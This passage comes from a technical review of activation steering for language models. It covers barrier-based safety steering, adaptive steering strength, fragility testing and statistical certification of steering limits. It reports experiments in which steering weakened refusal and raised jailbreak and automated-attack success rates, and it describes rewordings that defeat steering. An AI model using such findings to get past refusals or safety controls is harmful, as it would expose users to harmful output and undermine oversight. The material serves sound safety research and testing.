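If b rises throughout this movement, an activation that enters the allowed set can't leave it again. This is a form of invariance, but it covers only the steering steps taken before the next layer runs. The activation may also never enter the set, because the operator fixes the total distance it moves. If b starts at −3 and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, a total distance of 5 leaves it at −0.5, still outside the set. Zhao and colleagues state that every activation eventually enters the set if b always rises, but b could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off below zero.

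On Llama-3.1-8B, ODESteer raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 45.0% to 63.2%. Inference-Time Intervention, which steers along a fixed direction from a linear probe, reached 54.4%. A one-step version of ODESteer reached 62.1%, so most of the improvement comes from the nonlinear barrier, and taking many steps adds only about one point.

### Predicting where a reply will end up

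A barrier learned from labelled activations classifies the current activation, while reachability analysis determines which states the system can reach later. The backward reachable tube of a harmful region contains every state from which the system will enter that region whatever the controller does. For example, a car moving too fast to stop before a wall is already in the tube, even though it hasn't hit the wall. From any state outside the tube, some sequence of inputs avoids the harm, so an exactly computed tube can support a safety guarantee.

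Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, instead compute the set of states from which the unsteered model goes on to write offensive text. They train a network to predict the lowest safety score over the rest of the reply. If the scores for four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the ideal prediction at the first token is −0.2, so a monitor could flag the reply three tokens before the score turns negative. When the prediction falls to a threshold, their method, BRT-Align, samples small random changes to the activation and applies the one with the best predicted score.

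The sampled changes may not include one that is good enough, and Karnik and Bansal do not prove that steered replies stay outside the tube. Their state includes only the last token's activation at one layer, but the rest of the reply depends on all the stored keys and values.

On Llama-2-7B, the monitor caught 98% of unsafe replies but also flagged 25% of safe ones. This model gave unsafe replies to about 14% of prompts in one test set. At that rate, about six in ten alarms would be false, so many harmless replies would be steered. Among prompts that had led to offensive replies, steering made 54% to 85% of replies safe, depending on the model. Steered replies were also less similar to their prompts on all five models. One was inoffensive but meaningless, with a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

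Skifstad and colleagues object that methods of this kind need resource-intensive training and extra optimisation while the model runs. BRT-Align uses sampling to reduce the optimisation at runtime, and was usually two to four times faster than two earlier methods that compute gradients for each correction. Karnik and Bansal report that Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) use barrier functions to constrain next-token probabilities instead of activations.

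Measured against control theory's standard, the four methods that act on activations compare as follows:

| Method | What the theory establishes | What comes from data | Is the allowed set shown to be invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | Each corrected activation meets the probe's limit | The probe | Only at steered layers, where LiSeCo enforces the limit each time |
| BarrierSteer | Each correction meets the barrier condition | The barrier | Only locally, over one approximate step |
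| ODESteer | b rises while the steering steps continue | The barrier | Only during those steps |
| BRT-Align | No result about steered replies | The predicted safety score | No |

None of them shows that a set of acceptable texts is invariant.

### Adapting the strength to each activation

Some methods set aside the question of invariance and adjust the steering strength to each activation. MERA, which Hedström and colleagues published in 2025, is closest to LiSeCo. As Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write it, the strength is

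α = max(0, (λ − v·h)/|v|²)

This is the smallest push along v that raises v·h to a threshold λ, and it is zero if v·h is already at or above λ. The formula is LiSeCo's with a lower limit, except that the operator chooses v and λ differently.

In-Distribution Steering also limits how far the activation can go. It projects activations onto the directions in which they vary most, then measures each one's distance from the average for the target behaviour, in units of the usual spread. The allowed region contains the closest 95% of the examples. The method chooses the largest α that keeps the activation in this region. If no α does, it chooses the one that brings the activation closest to the region.

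The earlier cheerfulness example shows the rule in one dimension. The average cheerful component is 6.4 and v has length 5. If the components follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the region's upper edge is at 8.36. An activation with a component of 2 gets α = 1.27, and one with a component of 6 gets α = 0.47. Both end at that edge, well past the average. The projection in the experiments kept only 40% of the variance, so an activation can count as in-distribution while being unusual in all the directions the projection discards.

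Vogels and colleagues compared these rules with Contrastive Activation Addition at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5. A score of 1 means steering corrected every reply that lacked the target behaviour, and a negative score means it made matters worse. Averaged over six models and three open-ended tasks, In-Distribution Steering scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1. Its average perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.7 compared with 4.3. The two methods performed almost equally well on the refusal task. The comparison would be more convincing if the fixed strengths had been tuned to give the same perplexity.

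When the model gave one-token answers, MERA averaged 0.32, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for fixed-strength steering. In open-ended text it scored only 0.18, and some replies collapsed into repeated fragments. Vogels and colleagues had calibrated its threshold on a spam-detection task, which may have made the steering too strong on other tasks. But MERA's formula put v·h at or above the threshold in the collapsed replies too. The threshold constrains the activation in only one direction, so the allowed region can contain activations that produce nonsense.

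Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) uses a classifier as a dimmer switch. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train it to estimate the probability g that a token's activation comes from undesired text, and then apply that fraction of the steering:

h ← (1 − g)h + g × (steered h)

With activation addition at a global strength of 2, a token with g = 0.9 gets an effective strength of 1.8, and one with g = 0.05 gets 0.1. The toxicity classifier needed only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences for training.

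Their comparison is fairer because they chose the strength for each method under the same limits on side effects. Perplexity could rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. Within those limits, they looked for the lowest toxicity:

| Toxicity of replies | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Inference-Time Intervention, fixed strength | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
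| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, fixed strength | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Toxicity was 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points lower with MERA than with Inference-Time Intervention, the most similar fixed-strength method, which also steers along a probe's direction. Adding DSAS to Contrastive Activation Addition lowered toxicity by 1.0 to 5.0 points.

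These gains depend on the classifier. Because DSAS leaves most harmless tokens nearly untouched, an operator can raise the global strength without changing the averages much. But a harmless token that the classifier mistakes for a toxic one is steered at almost the full strength. At a global strength of 2 and g = 0.9, it gets nearly twice the steering that a fixed strength of 1 would apply. An operator should therefore measure the strength margin on the harmless prompts that the classifier gives the highest g.

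## Testing a steered model for fragility

A strength margin holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. To find out how a steered model will behave in use, an operator has to change those conditions and measure again. The changes should include innocent ones, such as a rephrased question or an unfamiliar subject, and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

### Four scores for every test

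Steering has made a model more fragile if a change in conditions lowers the steered model's score more than the unsteered model's. To test this, an operator needs to score both models under both ordinary and changed conditions.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, collected all four while steering against over-refusal, a model's habit of turning down harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also sent the model harmful requests, both plain and combined with jailbreak prompts, which are texts meant to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. A classifier rated the safety of the replies from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B, steered with a difference-in-means vector, scored as follows:

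| Safety score | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.04 |
| With jailbreak prompts | 0.55 | 0.27 | −0.28 |

Jailbreak prompts lower the steered model's score by 0.66 and the unsteered model's score by 0.42, so steering added 0.24 to the drop. Someone who tested only the steered model might attribute the whole drop to steering.

Even that figure can mislead, because the same weakening changes a score near 1 less than a score near 0.5. Suppose the scores are shares of safe replies, and steering lowers the log-odds of a safe reply by 1.2 on every request. A share of 0.97 then falls to 0.91 and a share of 0.55 falls to 0.27, which is close to what happened. Steering may therefore have weakened refusal about equally on plain requests and under attack, but the plain requests were too easy to reveal it. Equal weakening doesn't explain the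 result on Gemma-2-2B, where the same method raised the plain score from 0.92 to 0.96 and lowered the score under attack from 0.60 to 0.44, although the small rise may be noise. Adding borderline harmful requests to the ordinary test would make it more sensitive.

### What to change and what to hold fixed

| Test | What changes | What to hold fixed | Unsteered baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated abilities | Nothing | Questions and answer format | The same questions |
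| Related behaviours | Nothing | Prompts | The same prompts, with a separate score for each behaviour |
| Rewording | The wording | The meaning, and the vector and layer chosen on the original wording | The same reworded prompts |
| New domains | Subject, language or accompanying text | The strength, without retuning | The same new prompts |
| Adversarial pressure | Attempts to obtain harmful replies | The harmful requests and the number of attempts | The unsteered model, attacked afresh with the same effort |

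The tests of unrelated abilities and related behaviours measure nominal performance and provide the ordinary scores for the other three tests. Every comparison should use the same α, layers, token positions, sampling settings and judge, and should include a random vector of equal length as a control.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B to be more compliant and measured how often it refused harmful prompts from one benchmark. Steering lowered the refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one automatic judge and from 86% to 30% according to another, a drop four times as large in percentage points.

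A judge also needs a category for nonsense. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used a judge that sorts replies into safe, harmful and incomprehensible. If the judge had only the first two categories, a model that produced gibberish under strong steering would look perfectly resistant to attack.

### Unrelated abilities and related behaviours

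Tests of general knowledge and mathematics seldom reveal a problem. Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found almost no significant change in knowledge or mathematics scores. The one clear exception was a vector trained directly on example replies, which cut Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33%.

Behaviours closer to the target move much more. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, an enlarged version of the 2025 benchmark SteeringControl, measure this as entanglement:

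entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers all datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If three scores change by +0.10, −0.10 and 0, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.08. The formula counts an improvement the same as a loss, so an operator also needs the individual scores.

Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to three models and scored them on 18 datasets. Testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all the side effects they found. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, but entanglement with social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and with moral and political judgement exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% on the other two models. The largest loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination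 moved one model's political answers to the left by as much as 28% and another's to the right by as much as 25%.

Good scores on the target behaviour can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares how steering to reduce social stereotypes affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The aggregate scores did not show this difference, so it is worth recording which outputs disappeared as well as how many.

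### Reworded prompts

*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested four steering methods on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using yes/no questions about six traits and goals, such as conscientiousness. For each question, software searched for a rewording with nearly the same meaning that made the steered model least likely to give the target answer.

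Their most informative measure is the steering gain, which is how much steering raises the log-odds of the target answer compared with the unsteered model on the same wording. In the worst case, on Qwen3-14B, the gain was positive for 93% of the original questions but only 28% of the reworded ones.

Le and Le also report that rewording weakens steering on almost every question. This is truer of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B than of the other models. Random changes would lower the gain on about half of the questions. On Qwen3-4B, rewording lowered the gain on fewer than half of the questions in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and trait.

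Two of their other figures are weak evidence about steering. The steered models' confidence in the target answer fell to around 0.25 or lower, but the search stopped once confidence dropped below 0.3, so a successful search was almost certain to end with a low value. They give the unsteered models' confidence only for the original wording. On Qwen3-14B, that confidence was often about the same with and without steering, so the search may have shown mainly that yes/no answers are easy to flip.

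A search for failures produced all of these rewordings, and ordinary typos would probably do less harm. An operator should test both random and searched rewordings and report the results separately.

Rewording the examples used to build the vector can also change which layer is selected for steering. Le and Le used LayerNavigator, which scores layers by how clearly and consistently the example activations separate, and picks the highest. They report in their summary that rewording moved the selected layer by up to 17 positions, but the worst averages in their full results are 20 or 21. The layer moved by fewer than ten positions in about three quarters of the combinations.

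A change of layer matters little if neighbouring layers steer equally well, so Le and Le also tried every layer to find the one that worked best. In most cases, LayerNavigator's choice was further from that layer after rewording. For one trait on Qwen3-14B with ODESteer, the choice moved from the best layer to one 18 layers away. Building the vector from reworded examples partly restored its effect for two of the methods, including difference-in-means, but LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vector worked best.

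### New domains and misleading context

Steering can keep its intended effect in a new domain and still do harm there. Yang and colleagues' multilingual tests showed this for fluency. Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to answer from a supplied text rather than from what they had learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions with an updated text rose from 35% to between 52% and 57%, depending on the method. Without a text, accuracy hardly changed.

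They then supplied texts that were on topic but irrelevant to the question. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 46% of the questions correctly without steering, but only 21% to 25% with it. Steering reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

This failure follows from the aim of the steering, because a model that learns to rely on whatever text it receives will also rely on the wrong text. It is therefore useful to test the model in situations where the target behaviour would be a mistake.

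### Adversarial pressure

In the over-refusal experiments, Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. All five methods lowered the safety score on every model:

| Model | Unsteered score under attack | Change from steering, under attack | Change from steering, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | −0.19 to −0.30 | −0.10 to +0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.60 | −0.05 to −0.18 | −0.03 to +0.05 |
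| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | −0.08 to −0.15 | −0.08 to +0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | −0.10 to −0.16 | +0.04 |

Goyal and Daumé put the loss on Llama-3.1-8B at 35% to 55% of the unsteered score of 0.55. They had also designed the steering in these tests to preserve refusal of harmful requests, but this did not protect refusal under attack.

Xiong and colleagues considered a developer who steers a model only to make it more useful. They derived a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply. They used a separate vector to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. The JSON method clamps the activation's component along its vector to a target value, so it has no fixed strength.

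Both kinds of steering worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But on 400 plain harmful requests, compliance steering raised Llama-3-8B's share of harmful replies from 2% to 38.5%. Although a data format has no obvious connection with safety, JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's share from 0% to 11.5%.

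They also ran automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The main attack succeeded in 77% of cases on unsteered Llama-2-7B, 95% with compliance steering and 89% with JSON steering. Compliance steering also raised the success rates of two other attacks on the same model, from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the first increase amounts to five more successes.

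In one comparison by Xiong and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, compliance steering raised the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 36% without an attack and from 73% to 93% with one. The increase was smaller under attack, both in percentage points and in log-odds. Their results for this model don't support their description of steering as a "force multiplier" for attacks.

The two studies differ most on plain harmful requests, where Goyal and Daumé saw little damage and Xiong and colleagues saw a lot. How they set the steering strength may explain part of the difference. Goyal and Daumé chose α to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless-sounding requests and compliance with harmful ones. Xiong and colleagues looked for a strength that gave low refusal while keeping replies to harmless questions as good as the unsteered model's, and settled on 1.3. Checking plain harmful requests during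 tuning seems to protect the model's behaviour on them, but an operator still has to test attacks separately.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

A steering vector for an unrelated trait can weaken refusal, possibly because it points partly against the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Steering against this direction pushes the model towards complying with harmful prompts.

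Li and colleagues tested this on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. They calculated each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how much the attack success rate changed per unit of steering strength. Similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in this change across vectors in five models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

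The relationship was steeper in larger models. On Qwen 14B, each unit of strength raised attack success by about 18 percentage points more for a vector with a cosine 0.1 lower. On Llama 7B, the difference was about 4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. Part of the difference may come from the units, since a strength of 1 changes the activations more in a model with longer steering vectors.

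If the overlap caused the damage, removing it from the vector should repair the model. Li and colleagues found that it consistently reduced the effect on attack success. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that most of the damage can remain. They steered three models on corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and compared this repair with removing a direction they had trained for the purpose:

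| Average attack success | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steered, refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steered, trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid between 13% and 45% of the increase. Overlap with that direction is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check, but a vector at right angles to it isn't necessarily safe. According to Li and Kasneci, this is because several directions contribute to refusal, so removing the best-known one leaves the others exposed.

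### Disguised prompts and the first generated tokens

A related explanation is that steering a model to be more willing to answer harmless requests would also affect harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts. Goyal and Daumé projected Qwen-2.5-7B's activations onto two dimensions and found that these disguised requests lay close to harmless ones.

Xiong and colleagues argue that steering itself moves harmful prompts towards the harmless region. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, 60.8% of harmful prompts fell on the harmless side after compliance steering, and 58.2% after JSON steering. This is weak evidence, because such maps distort distances. The two kinds of steering also had very different effects on refusal, despite these similar percentages. By the stricter of the two judges, compliance steering lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering lowered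 it only to 83%.

The remaining explanation is that a small effect of steering on the first few words could change the whole reply, because those words usually settle whether the model refuses or complies, and the rest continues from them. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models along 125 harmful replies and found the largest differences at the first few tokens. They measured the size of the differences but not their direction, so the result doesn't establish that steering made refusal less likely.

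Li and Kasneci's training procedure gives better evidence. On harmful prompts, they trained their direction using only the probabilities of refusal words in the first four tokens, and the attack success rate on complete replies fell. This suggests that the opening of a reply matters a great deal. A more direct test would be to steer the model only after its first ten tokens. If the model still refused, steering the opening would account for most of the damage.

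### Whether fragility grows with steering strength

Measuring how fragility depends on steering strength requires testing the model at several strengths. Xiong and colleagues predict the relationship with a simple model in which each harmful prompt has a refusal score, the language model refuses if the score is above a threshold, and steering shifts every score by an amount proportional to α.

To see what this implies, suppose the threshold is 0 and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Plain harmful prompts average 2, prompts with a jailbreak average 0.5, and each unit of α lowers every score by 0.5:

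| Share of prompts answered | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 2% | 7% | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| With a jailbreak | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| Difference | 15 points | 29 points | 43 points | 53 points | 53 points | 43 points |

At α = 1, the rise is only 4 points on the plain test but 19 on the attack test. The difference between the two rows grows at first, then shrinks at high strengths only because the model also answers most plain harmful prompts by then. A negative α makes the model more robust.

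Li and colleagues came closest to testing this prediction, measuring attack success at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Changes were mostly below 15 points on plain harmful requests and often above 30 under simple attacks. Some plain requests were exceptions, such as on Qwen 14B, where steering towards self-awareness raised the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 42%. Adding a simple attack raised it to 80%.

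Their regression, however, uses only the two extreme strengths, −1.5 and 1.5. If strong steering damaged refusal equally in both directions, attack success would be the same at both strengths and the slope would be zero. Detecting that damage requires a comparison with α = 0, so an operator's own sweep should include one.

Other studies give only partial evidence on whether stronger steering makes a model more sensitive to rewording or misleading context, so the question remains open. Xiong and colleagues varied the strength of compliance steering from 0 to 2 on Llama-3-8B, but they measured refusal of plain harmful prompts and the quality of ordinary replies, without attacks. Siu and colleagues normally discard any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. Dropping this filter often more than doubled entanglement, but it could change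 the layer as well as the strength, so the increase may not be due to strength alone. Goyal and Daumé used one tuned strength for each method and model, and Le and Le kept the strength of their added vectors at 1.

Steering designed for safety has the opposite effect. When Tran and colleagues increased the strength of BarrierSteer, attacks succeeded less often, but refusals of harmless prompts increased. The effect of steering strength on vulnerability to attack therefore depends on whether the steering makes the model refuse more or less.

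### Is there a trade between performance and robustness?

Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods with the largest gains in helpfulness often lost the most robustness. On Llama-3.2-3B, difference-in-means steering had both the largest gain in compliance with harmless-sounding requests, 32 percentage points, and the largest loss of safety under attack, 15 points. But robustness can also fall without a gain in helpfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, one trained vector lowered compliance on a second over-refusal test by 21 points and safety under attack by 19 points.

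Several vectors and methods keep the benefit of steering with smaller side effects, which is further evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. Xiong and colleagues built a compliance vector from harmless instructions paired with complying replies and harmful instructions paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful replies to plain requests was 5% with this vector, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. Under attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%, respectively. The model refused 1% of harmless prompts with the new vector, compared with 0% with the original and 2% without steering.

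Siu and colleagues reduced side effects by steering only on prompts that resemble the target. When they steered models to stop refusing, this method kept the full effect of unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked less well for social bias because those test questions resembled ordinary prompts, so the method steered too often.

Li and Kasneci's trained direction is the strongest case against a fixed trade-off between steering and robustness. Removing it from the steering vector brought attack success close to or below the unsteered level while largely preserving the steering effect. They interpret this as proof that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part. But removing a direction can also add a push towards refusal, and the results below the unsteered level suggest that this happened too. For example, suppose the steering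 vector is (1, 0), where the first number measures the intended effect and the second measures refusal. Removing its component along (0.2, −0.98) leaves about (0.96, 0.2), which keeps 96% of the effect and now encourages refusal. Their training objective also rewards refusal above the unsteered level, within limits on false refusals. The repair may therefore work partly by adding protection, though it is just as useful to an operator either way.

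Steering not intended as a safety measure sometimes improved robustness too. Li and colleagues found that steering towards cooperation with other AI systems or towards anti-LGBTQ views lowered attack success. The vector for anti-LGBTQ views also aligned with the refusal direction. Steering can therefore make a model harder to attack but worse in other ways, which is a reason to score related behaviours as well as attacks.

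These results fit interference between directions better than the waterbed effect, which requires a feedback loop that most of these methods lack. An operator can check whether a trade-off is avoidable by testing several vectors for the same behaviour, with each vector's strength set to give the same benefit. If attack success differs between them, at least part of the vulnerability comes from the choice of vector.

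## Setting a strength limit and stating what it guarantees

Fragility tests produce many scores, but a deployed model is steered at one strength. To choose that strength, an operator has to decide which test conditions count and how far below the first failure to stay, then check that the tests used enough prompts to support the choice.

### A worked limit

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator steers at a strength of 2 and allows at most 2% of replies to fail, meaning that a judge marks them as unsafe, wrong or incoherent. The failure rate first exceeds 2% at a strength of 5 on ordinary prompts and at 2.4 on perturbed prompts, which include rewordings, new subjects and attacks. The strength margin is therefore 5/2 = 2.5 on ordinary prompts and 2.4/2 = 1.2 on perturbed prompts.

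The operator should use the smaller margin, because users and attackers choose the prompts. Suppose the operator wants to stay a factor of 1.5 below the first failure. The perturbed tests give a limit of 2.4/1.5 = 1.6, so the operator should reduce the strength from 2 to 1.6. The ordinary tests would give 5/1.5 = 3.3, and averaging the two failure points would give 3.7/1.5 = 2.5, but the model already fails on perturbed prompts at both strengths. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that stress-tests steering methods, likewise scores robustness by the worst result across its stress tests, not the mean.

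The factor of 1.5 is a judgement. Engineers usually use gain margins of 2 to 4, based on long experience with machines, but nobody has comparable experience with steered language models.

### Allowing for sampling error

A model that never fails in 300 trials may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% at p = 1.0%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0%. An operator who tests five strengths has five chances to pass a bad one by luck. Splitting the 5% equally allows 1% for each strength, which raises the bound to about 1.5%.

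The trials also have to be independent. If failure depends almost entirely on the prompt, 300 replies made up of thirty to each of ten prompts count as only ten trials. With no failures in ten trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method for choosing settings. The operator lists candidate strengths, sets a maximum acceptable failure rate, and assumes that every candidate is unsafe until the data show otherwise. For each candidate, the operator computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer, if the true failure rate were exactly at the maximum. The operator certifies the strength if its p-value is small enough.

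With five candidates and 95% confidence, the simplest correction certifies only p-values of 1% or less. Testing the strengths in a fixed order avoids this penalty. Each strength may then use the full 5%, provided the operator stops at the first one that misses it and chose the order before looking at the data. Suppose the operator runs 300 fresh perturbed prompts at each strength, with a limit of 2%:

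| Strength | Failures | p-value | Certified with shared confidence? | Certified in order, weakest first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.017 | No | Yes |
| 1.8 | 3 | 0.15 | No | No, stop here |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.28 | No | No |

At a strength of 2, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, even though the observed rate of 1.3% looks acceptable. Testing the strengths in order certifies a limit of 1.6, the same as the margin gave.

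Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, all the certified settings meet the limit at once. The operator can therefore pick whichever certified strength has the largest effect, even using the same data. Adding requirements doesn't lower the confidence, because a strength must pass all of them, so its largest p-value determines whether it is certified. The guarantee also holds if the failure rate doesn't rise steadily with strength. Conformal risk control, a related method, needs a loss that moves in only one direction, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains. Steering isn't guaranteed to meet this condition, because one vector can produce different behaviours at different strengths.

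The certified rate is an average over prompts. If 1% of prompts are in Korean and the steered model fails on every one of them, it can still meet a 2% limit on the failure rate.

### When deployment differs from the test

Learn then Test assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in use. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) states that, for a closely related method, a limit of α on the error rate weakens to α + ε if the two distributions differ by ε. The same arithmetic applies here, so if 5% of the prompts in use are of a kind missing from the tests, a certified limit of 2% becomes about 7%.

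Attackers break the assumption more thoroughly because they choose prompts that make the model fail. Even an unskilled attacker who tries 100 independent prompts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that exploits social conformity in language models. The attack doesn't change the question, so the standard correction for a changed mix of inputs has no effect.

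Testing on attacked inputs recovers part of the guarantee. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) proves, for classifiers and small perturbations, that such testing can keep accuracy close to its target over a range of attack strengths. Using stronger attacks during calibration moves that range upwards without widening it. Attacks on language models have no single measure of strength, so an operator should state the attack method and the number of attempts along with the limit.

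### Statistical guarantees in steering so far

Nobody appears to have applied Learn then Test to α itself. The closest method is MERA, which steers only when a probe's score crosses a threshold. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, choose that threshold from ten candidates. A candidate qualifies if it raises accuracy on N calibration questions by more than

√(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

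where K is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance of error. If none qualifies, MERA leaves the model unsteered. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 300, accuracy has to rise by more than 11.3 percentage points.

That formula is meant for quantities between 0 and 1, but steering can change the score on one question by −1, 0 or +1. Because this range is twice as wide, the same inequality requires a rise twice as large, 22.5 points. The rule was still cautious in practice. Across 60 combinations of model, task and scoring method, MERA improved accuracy in 24, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two. The guarantee covers only accuracy on the calibrated task, and Hedström and colleagues warn that other abilities may suffer.

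Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, limits the damage instead. For seven behaviours on four models, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect whose loss on three benchmarks stayed within a budget, using 95% lower confidence bounds. Raj then froze each choice and tested it on new questions:

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Nonzero strengths chosen | Still effective and within budget on new questions |
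|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Raj tested up to four strengths in each direction without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some probably passed by luck. The 1-point budget is also hard to verify with about 1,500 questions per benchmark. If harmless steering changes the outcome on 5% of questions, equally often for better and worse, the confidence bound lies about one point below the observed change. The harmless steering would then fail the check on a single benchmark about half the time.

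The budget limited losses only on the benchmarks it included. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test, which was not included, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. In open-ended text, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score.

Conformal methods can also limit unnecessary steering. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) bounds how often a safety method interferes with replies that were already safe. The bound holds even if the method predicts danger poorly, but the method must then intervene less. Bista and colleagues measured this kind of tradeoff in an email filter built on GPT-4o. Their method cut false alarms from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the share of unwanted emails it caught fell from 89% to 56%. A gated steering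 method with a guaranteed false-alarm rate could likewise miss much of what it was meant to correct.

### A checklist for claimed guarantees

- Which quantity does the guarantee bound? It may be an activation, a probe score, a token probability or behaviour. Only the last is what users see, and getting from any of the others to behaviour takes a further assumption.
- Over which inputs does it hold? The guarantee in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) excludes prompts that start too close to the boundary or beyond it, and it lapses if the activation enters a region where the controller loses its influence. An operator should measure how many real prompts fall outside such conditions.
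- How much model error does it allow? Fine-tuning or compression changes the model, and many guarantees allow for no change at all.
- Did someone prove the constants or sample them? If a constant is the largest of 50 sampled values, a new sample from the same source still has about a 2% chance of exceeding it.
- In which direction does the bound run? An upper bound on damage can justify a strength. A lower bound on damage shows that some harm will occur but not how much.

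Applied to guarantees from earlier sections and to the worked example, the checklist gives:

| Guarantee | Quantity | Inputs | Model error allowed | Constants | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical LQR gain margin | Stability of the loop | Every starting state | Gain off by any factor above one half | Proved | Rules out growing errors |
| Activation-LQR | Distance from planned activations | Prompts that start close enough | Curvature up to an estimated maximum | Sampled | Upper bound on error |
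| LiSeCo | Probe score | All, at corrected layers | None in the probe | Trained probe | Keeps the score within its limit |
| Wolf and colleagues' ceiling | Chance of a correct answer | Most unrelated questions | None beyond random noise | Fitted | Lower bound on damage |
| MERA | Accuracy on one task | Questions like the calibration set | None | Sampled, with stated confidence | Lower bound on benefit |
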